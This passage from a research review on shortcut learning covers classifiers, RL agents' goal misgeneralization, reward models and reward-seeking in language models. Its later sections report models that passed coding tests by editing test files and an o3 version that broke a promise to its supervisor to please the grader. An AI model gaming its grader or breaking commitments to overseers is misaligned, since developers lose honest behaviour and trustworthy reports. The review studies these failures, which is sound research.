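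They then supplied correction methods with labels for one shortcut, the other, or both. Each accuracy below is the reported ordinary accuracy minus the reported gap for that kind of image.

| Training | Ordinary mix | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
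| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DFR, background labels | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR, both labels | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Group DRO, given only background labels, raised accuracy by 9.5 points on images where the background conflicted and lowered it by 17.3 points on images where the object conflicted. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points. Accuracy on the rarest images, where both conflicted, rose by 11 points, so anyone tracking only the worst group would have seen an improvement. DFR showed a smaller version of the same trade-off.

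Gradient starvation may be the reason. Once training suppresses the background feature, that feature no longer reduces the gradient for learning the extra object, which still matches the label 95% of the time.

Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes had a related problem. After one pass through the data, a standard network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. *Just Train Twice* reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when its first network stopped after one pass. Stopping it after two passes reversed both effects.

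Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. There is only weak evidence that corrections for other shortcuts amplify this one. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before the last layer was retrained on images with altered textures or backgrounds, and by 36 points afterward. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three images.

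Their remedy trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, it kept accuracy within six points of the ordinary score even when both shortcuts conflicted with the core feature. It works only for shortcuts identified in advance.

### Restoring a shortcut from inside the network

A correction may also leave the shortcut it targets inside the network. DFR does so by design, since it changes only the last layer. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, asked whether the original last layer would still respond if that leftover signal became stronger. Probe accuracy cannot show this. On Waterbirds, a probe predicted the background within each bird type with 85.0% accuracy after standard training and 84.6% on average after seven correction methods.

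The test needs a set of examples labelled with both the class and the shortcut. It has four steps.

1. Within each class, subtract the average activations for one shortcut value from the average for the other. To keep the label itself out of this difference, first remove half of whatever lies along the line between the class averages. Scale the result to length 1 and call it *u*.
2. Skip the class if the two shortcut values overlap too much along *u*, or if either has fewer than 20 examples.
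3. Take a test example with activations *h* from a class with average *m*, and replace *h* with *h* + 2(*u*·(*h* − *m*))*u*. This triples the example's distance from the class average along *u*.
4. Pass the altered activations to the network's own last layer and record the answers.

Suppose a corrected Waterbirds network has the score *s* = 2*b* + 0.8*g*, where the bird signal *b* and the background signal *g* are each ±1, and both backgrounds are equally common in each class. The network classifies a conflicting image correctly, with a margin of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Tripling the background signal changes the margin to 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the network misclassifies the image. If the background weight were 0.5, the margin after tripling would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the network would still be correct.

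Lu and Ji ran the test on Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs, in which small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. Their comparison included unlearning methods, which try to make a trained network forget something specific. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after restoration for one of these, an adapted version of NegGrad+.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
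| Standard | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| DFR | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |

On CelebA, the four corrected networks started within about two points of each other in worst-group accuracy and finished as much as 32 points apart. Their initial accuracy on conflicting inputs therefore did not show which networks had largely stopped responding to the shortcut and which still responded to a stronger version of it. Moving the activations along random directions instead changed worst-group accuracy by about a tenth of a point on average, so the drops are not a general effect of disturbing the network.

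The size of the drops depends heavily on the settings. On CelebA, the average drop across the corrected networks was 38.7 points when Lu and Ji removed none of the label direction, 32.2 when they removed half and 1.9 when they removed all of it. The 1.9 may be partly a result of the method, because a last layer whose weights lie near the label direction barely responds to changes perpendicular to it. With half removed, choosing *u* by the network's predicted class instead of the true one reduced the drop from 32.2 to 25.5 points.

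After standard training, the Waterbirds networks also had far lower worst-group accuracy than those in the main results of Sagawa, Kirichenko and their colleagues.

A large drop means that the shortcut is still connected to the answer, but the test exaggerates the shortcut, so it does not show that ordinary inputs or further training would bring the shortcut back. A small drop does not prove that the shortcut is gone, since a nonlinear change to the activations might still restore it. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that deleting the shortcut from the activations was not straightforward on Waterbirds, even with full knowledge of the shortcut, because the network's representation entangles it with other features.

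### Finding conflicting inputs when nobody has named the shortcut

Each of these tests requires someone to identify the shortcut first. One alternative is to train several classifiers that agree on the training data and look for inputs on which they differ. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network whose shared body feeds two output layers, called heads. Both heads learn to predict the training labels, while on a second, unlabelled set of images, training pushes their predictions towards statistical independence.

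Training the heads to be independent works better than training them to disagree, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to the other relies on the same feature. The training penalty is the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. For two equally common labels, it is ln 2, or 0.69, whether the heads always agree or always disagree. It is zero for a head that follows the bird and a head that follows the background if the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled images.

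The method then ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. The head that gets more of them right becomes the classifier. On Waterbirds at *p* = 1, with 16 labels, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. On stacked digits and vehicles at *p* = 1, the method scored over 75%, while standard training, Group DRO and *Just Train Twice* did no better than guessing.

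The method needs unlabelled images in which bird and background disagree. In these experiments, the unlabelled images came from a set in which the two were unrelated. If bird and background still agreed in 95% of the unlabelled images, a perfect bird head and a perfect background head would have a mutual information of about 0.49, and the penalty would push training away from the pair it should find. The method was also weaker on ordinary CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. *Just Train Twice* reached 81.1% with group labels to choose its settings and 40.6% without them.

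Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after the other. The first uses standard training. The second must fit the same labels and also pay a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. If the networks give "waterbird" probabilities of *a* and *b*, the penalty for an image is

−ln(*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*)

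The disagreement loss is 1.71 when both networks assign probability 0.9 to the same class, and 0.20 when one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1. Because the networks do not share a body, the second can learn a feature that the first never encoded. A shared pretrained body might already have lost that feature.

This approach assumes that at least one rule fits both the training data and the new data. Its penalty also encourages the networks to disagree on every unlabelled image, including those where bird and background agree and both networks should give the same answer. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest either averaging the networks, which makes the combined answer uncertain where they disagree, or using a few labels to pick one. Without those labels, we can't tell whether the second network uses the core feature or another shortcut, such as the extra object in UrbanCars.

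For text, Ravuru and Srivastava search for the shortcut directly and then test whether the network uses it. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and a different model checks the result. If the network's probability for the associated label falls, the network was using the pattern.

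On MultiNLI, the pipeline kept ten patterns, including shared words between the two sentences and negation in the second. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, used six. Neither network used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show which shortcut a network relies on.

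The patterns also worked as substitutes for group labels. DFR with groups based on the patterns reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% on CivilComments, compared with 70.1% for the hand-labelled version by Kirichenko and colleagues. Without being given the relevant groups, the pipeline recovered six of the dataset's eight demographic categories, missing "male" and "female".

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the search cannot find shortcuts such as topic or writing style, because no short true-or-false program captures them. The rewriting step often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect can overstate what any single one contributes. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, six no longer had the original label. Before rewriting, the pipeline checks whether the network still gives the associated answer on training examples that contain the pattern but have a different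 label. At *p* = 1 there are no such examples, so this step cannot pass a perfect shortcut on for testing.

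## Do reinforcement-learning agents and language models show the same pattern?

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labels. The network, called an agent, picks an action at each step, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A shortcut here is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal on most training levels but different behaviour elsewhere.

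Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. It could still get through the level, but it no longer headed for the coin. They called this goal misgeneralization.

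The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level (*p* = 1), so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. The result shows that the agent follows the shortcut on conflicting inputs, but not whether its activations encode the coin's position.

### How often the two goals must conflict

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues defined conflicting inputs for agents. A level is one layout of the game, and a policy's return on a level is the total reward the policy collects there, with later rewards counting for less.

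- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than *C*.

Suppose a mouse in a maze has the true goal of reaching a piece of cheese and the proxy goal of reaching the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. A maze with the cheese elsewhere usually distinguishes the goals, but not if the cheese is on the way to the corner. The share of non-distinguishing mazes in training corresponds to *p*.

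If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 − *p* in average return. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible can therefore end with that policy whenever *p* is at least 0.99. A classifier's shortcut can be missed in its ordinary test score for the same reason. The theorem that Abdel Sadek and colleagues build on this arithmetic shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. It includes no simplicity bias, so it doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn.

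They then trained agents in three small grid worlds. Each batch used newly generated levels, so memorising levels can't explain the results. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column gives the approximate share needed for agents to follow the true goal under standard training.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
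|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that kept collecting keys wasted time.

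When distinguishing levels were too rare, agents did well on ordinary levels and earned a high proxy reward on distinguishing ones, so they failed because they followed the proxy, not because they were generally confused. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun that it was enough for 2% of levels to be distinguishing, but they tested no smaller share above zero. The later results show that 2% is not a general threshold.

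The change from proxy to true goal also seems to be gradual across levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze, keeping the walls and starting point fixed. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels, or with better methods, went to the cheese in more of those positions. This resembles how a classifier's conflicting inputs cross zero margin at different times. But they compared separately trained agents, so the result doesn't show one agent's reliance shifting during training.

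### Training on levels where the agent falls short

Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. A mouse that always heads for the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. An algorithm that keeps choosing high-regret levels will therefore supply levels where the proxy and the goal conflict, even if nobody has identified the proxy. Group DRO does something similar for classifiers, but it needs group labels.

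The objective is to minimise regret on the worst possible mix of levels. In the basic setting, the policy sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most *ε* therefore has regret of at most *ε* on every level, and on any mix of levels it meets later. Choosing levels by low return would not give this guarantee, because the algorithm could settle on mazes that no policy can solve.

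Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions. The simpler one stores the highest-regret levels found so far and trains the agent on them again. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both require a value for the best possible return on each level. The team either estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved there or computed it exactly with a program that solved the level.

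In Cheese in the Corner, every version led agents to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. With the practical estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low and the algorithm did not select them.

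That failure points to a difference between agents and classifiers. A conflicting photograph comes with its correct label, so training on it changes the weights however wrong the network's answer is. But a distinguishing level teaches an agent about the true goal only if the agent sometimes reaches that goal. The method also requires a correct reward on distinguishing levels and some way to generate them. When the training distribution contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

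### Whether one agent holds both goals

These experiments measured behaviour, so they leave open whether an agent that runs to the corner also encodes the cheese. Mini and colleagues examined this question in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, trained on mazes with the cheese in or near the top-right corner. In other mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels (map-like sheets of activations) that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly steer the mouse by changing these channels.

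This network encoded the core feature and relied on it in some situations while following the shortcut in others. Among agents, it is the closest match to the classifier results, but it is only one network. The cheese was also not always exactly in the corner during training, which separated the goals slightly, so the finding is weak evidence about agents trained at *p* = 1. The gradual takeover that Qiu and colleagues recorded in parity networks also has no direct counterpart here. Gridworld agents can develop in stages during a single run, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. That order fits a proxy giving way to the true goal, but it could also occur without any proxy.

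### Language models that learn an answer letter or a hint

BERT-based text classifiers fit the pattern well, since refitting their last layers recovered much of the core feature on MultiNLI and CivilComments. Models that generate answers can learn shortcuts from the fine-tuning data or the rewards used later in training.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the first route in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with Llama 3 8B, a small open language model. They used COCONUT, a method that replaces written reasoning steps with a few latent tokens, which are lists of activations that the model feeds back to itself. The training data were multiple-choice questions, rearranged so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. In the test questions, the correct answers were spread evenly across the options.

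After this training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original questions. An even spread over the incorrect options would give 25%. Accuracy on the test questions was only slightly lower, so the model still answered many of them from their content. The preference for C seems to have determined the answer mainly when the content gave a weak signal, as a leftover shortcut margin would.

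The answer letter is an unusual shortcut, however, because a model can prefer C without using any feature of the question. This is more like favouring the landbird majority in Waterbirds than relying on the background. Leaning towards C when unsure would also have been a good strategy on the training data.

Their other experiment is closer to the classifier tests. It used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. For each question, a language model wrote a passage that pointed to the answer without stating it. They trained one model with these passages and another without them.

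| Test questions | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passage points to the right answer | Just over 60% | Nearly 100% |
| No passage | Just over 60% | 13% |
| Passage points to a wrong answer | Just over 60% | Nearly 0% |

In training, the passage always pointed to the right answer (*p* = 1), and behaviour diverged completely when the passage pointed to a wrong one. The 13% also suggests that fine-tuning on the shortcut suppressed an ability the model would otherwise have had. A probe or a refit on questions with misleading passages could test whether the model still encoded that ability, but the experiment measured only answers.

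Zhang and colleagues blame the latent tokens, because errors that followed the passage rose from 20% after the first pass through the data, which used written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second. But the second pass also trained the model further on the shortcut. Their own swapping experiment, on models trained on a different task, is evidence against latent tokens as the cause. When they swapped latent tokens between questions, Llama's accuracy barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written reasoning lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. If the answers barely depend on the latent tokens, the shortcut probably affects them in some other way.

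### Irrelevant details in physics problems

A model can also be sensitive to an irrelevant detail while its answers stay correct. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of four physics problems that differ in one detail, and used algebra software to prove that the detail cannot affect the answer. In one set, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the problems also mention the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 36 J whether the floor measured 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave to that answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

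A set counted as sensitive if some change in the detail cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive on 50.0% of the 140 scored sets and Llama 3.1 8B on 22.9%. Only 25 sets were sensitive for both models. The largest effects came when the irrelevant number was close to the correct answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 N·m, mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 N·m reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

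A linear probe on Qwen's activations predicted which sets were sensitive before the model wrote anything. Given one sensitive and one stable set, it ranked the sensitive one higher 76% of the time. A simple classifier based on how uncertain the model was about its next word did so 73% of the time, and there was too little data to tell which was better. The probe predicts whether an irrelevant detail will affect the model, but it doesn't test whether the activations encode the relevant quantities or the physical law, so it is not evidence about the core feature.

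Mishra and colleagues also switched off four attention heads, which are components that move information between words, on 20 strongly sensitive sets. This turned the drop in confidence into a rise, while accuracy on 40 other sets stayed about the same (70.0% before, 71.3% after). Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. In this one model, part of the reliance on the irrelevant detail therefore comes from a few components that the model doesn't need to answer correctly. These components resemble the separate shortcut neurons in toy networks. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model.

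Nobody has shown that these details correlated with the right answers in the training data, so it is not known whether they are shortcuts in the sense used so far. The experiment measures reliance on irrelevant details but doesn't show how training produced that reliance.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement. It learns from pairs of responses of which people preferred one. The usual method gives each response a score *r* and sets the probability that people prefer response *w* to response *l* at

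1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*))))

Training a reward model minimises log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's. This is the two-label classification loss with that difference as the margin, so the argument for gradient starvation applies directly. If longer answers usually win and length is easy to extract, the model can fit most pairs by scoring length, which leaves little gradient for learning quality.

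Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that a standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with response length, and less strongly with tone and with sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing with whatever they say). Their remedy, PRISM, adds two penalties. One penalises the squared correlation between the scores and each suspected shortcut in a batch, and the other adjusts the margin for how much the two responses being compared differ in those shortcuts. PRISM reduced all three correlations to almost zero.

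On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the score rose from 83.6 to 87.8 with the same type of base model, though other corrected models reached 87.0. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, PRISM chose the better response in 90.6% of easy comparisons but only 46.9% of hard ones. Guessing would get about 50% of the hard ones right, and one competing model scored 53.0%. Removing the correlation with three known shortcuts evidently left others in place, as happened in UrbanCars.

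These results show reliance on shortcuts and a split between easy and hard comparisons. Nobody in this work froze a biased reward model and refitted its last layer to test whether the model had also learned to recognise quality.

### When the shortcut is the grader

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, a grader scores each response. The grader may be a reward model or a program that runs tests on the model's code. The model could learn to do what its developers and users intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

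In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built conflicting inputs for this case. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They measure this in four steps.

1. Choose two mutually exclusive behaviours, such as building Python lists with a compact expression or with an explicit loop.
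2. Generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader rewards the first behaviour and users prefer the second. Write a matching collection with the preferences reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection. The documents describe only what is rewarded or preferred and never show a model acting on it.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often each uses the first behaviour.

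*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) defines the grader gap as the rate of the first behaviour in the model copy taught that the grader rewards it, minus the rate in the other copy. The documents used to teach the copies need to name a second party, such as users, as well as the grader, because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. Some collections of documents named OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law instead of users.

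They applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Each version needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader over each of its three rivals grew from the early to the late versions. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

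They then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
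|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The made-up Waterbirds score helps interpret the last column. Let *g* be +1 if the grader rewards breaking the promise and −1 if it rewards keeping it, and let *d* be the same for leadership. Suppose the log-odds of breaking it are a constant plus *v*·*g* + *u*·*d*. Since *g* and *d* always have opposite signs here, the log-odds differ by 2(*v* − *u*) between the two copies. On this reading, *v* − *u* rose from about 0.4 to 2.1. The measurement gives only this difference, which would be zero for a model that followed both parties equally or ignored both.

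This is good evidence of behaviour splitting on conflicting inputs, and the best evidence for language models that reliance shifts over a single run. The shift is toward the shortcut, whereas in the parity networks the core feature took over. Evidence that the models encode both features is thinner. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on finishing the task, and broke its promise, but Højmark and colleagues say they hand-picked such transcripts. They also cite Anthropic's report that linear probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments with easily exploited grading from others, and that this distinction grew during training. That result bears on whether the model encodes the shortcut, but it does not test whether the model still encodes the developers' intentions.

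### How far to trust the o3 result

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers think this copy had learned its role poorly and the original model already favoured the grader.

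They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded passing the tests. Both models had learned to pass by editing the test files. The average grader gap for one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 trend comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Either Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking or the measurement missed it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The o3 result shows that reliance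 on the grader can grow during training, but not that it usually does.

### Why more varied training may strengthen this shortcut

In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird, so every conflicting photograph penalises reliance on the background. Reinforcement learning has no separate label for what the developers intended. When the grader rewards something they did not want, the model gets the reward by following the grader instead of their intentions, so conflicting inputs push it towards the shortcut. In *Freeze then Train*'s terms, the grader is a shortcut with almost no noise, and every grading mistake adds noise to the core feature. The Redwood models fit this account, since their training rewarded unintended behaviour and their grader gaps grew.

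Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread when nobody rewards it directly. Their formalism recovers the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a training step multiplies the probability of each response by a weight *w* that is larger for better-rewarded responses. The average level of a trait *z* then changes by

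Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average *w*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait tends to accompany high reward. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, with a weight of 1.2 for correct ones and 0.8 for the rest. If 60% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones flatter the user, flattery rises from 50% to 52% in one step, although the reward depends only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

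According to the equation, a shortcut grows stronger through its correlation with reward, which plays the same role as *p* does in classifiers. Unlike supervised training, this process cannot strengthen a trait that never appears in the model's own responses, because such a trait has no covariance with reward.

Van der Weij and colleagues present a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026). It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models.

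*Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Variety could have this effect because it reduces how often training can reinforce a trick that works in only one environment. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps spread evenly over its environments. Training can reinforce such a trick on 1,000 steps if there are 10 environments, but on only 100 steps if there are 100. It can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere on all 10,000 steps in both cases. In the toy model, even a strategy that is very unlikely at the start of training can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

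Variety helped the maze agents only when it included levels on which the proxy earned less than the true goal. Adding environments does not create such a conflict for a model that pursues whatever the grader rewards, because that strategy works in all of them. Following the developers' intent also works across environments as long as the graders reward it, so variety alone does not determine which strategy a model learns. The o3 run does not test the hypothesis about variety, because Højmark and colleagues compared versions with different amounts of training and did not vary its diversity. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on few or many environments and then measure each copy's grader gap.
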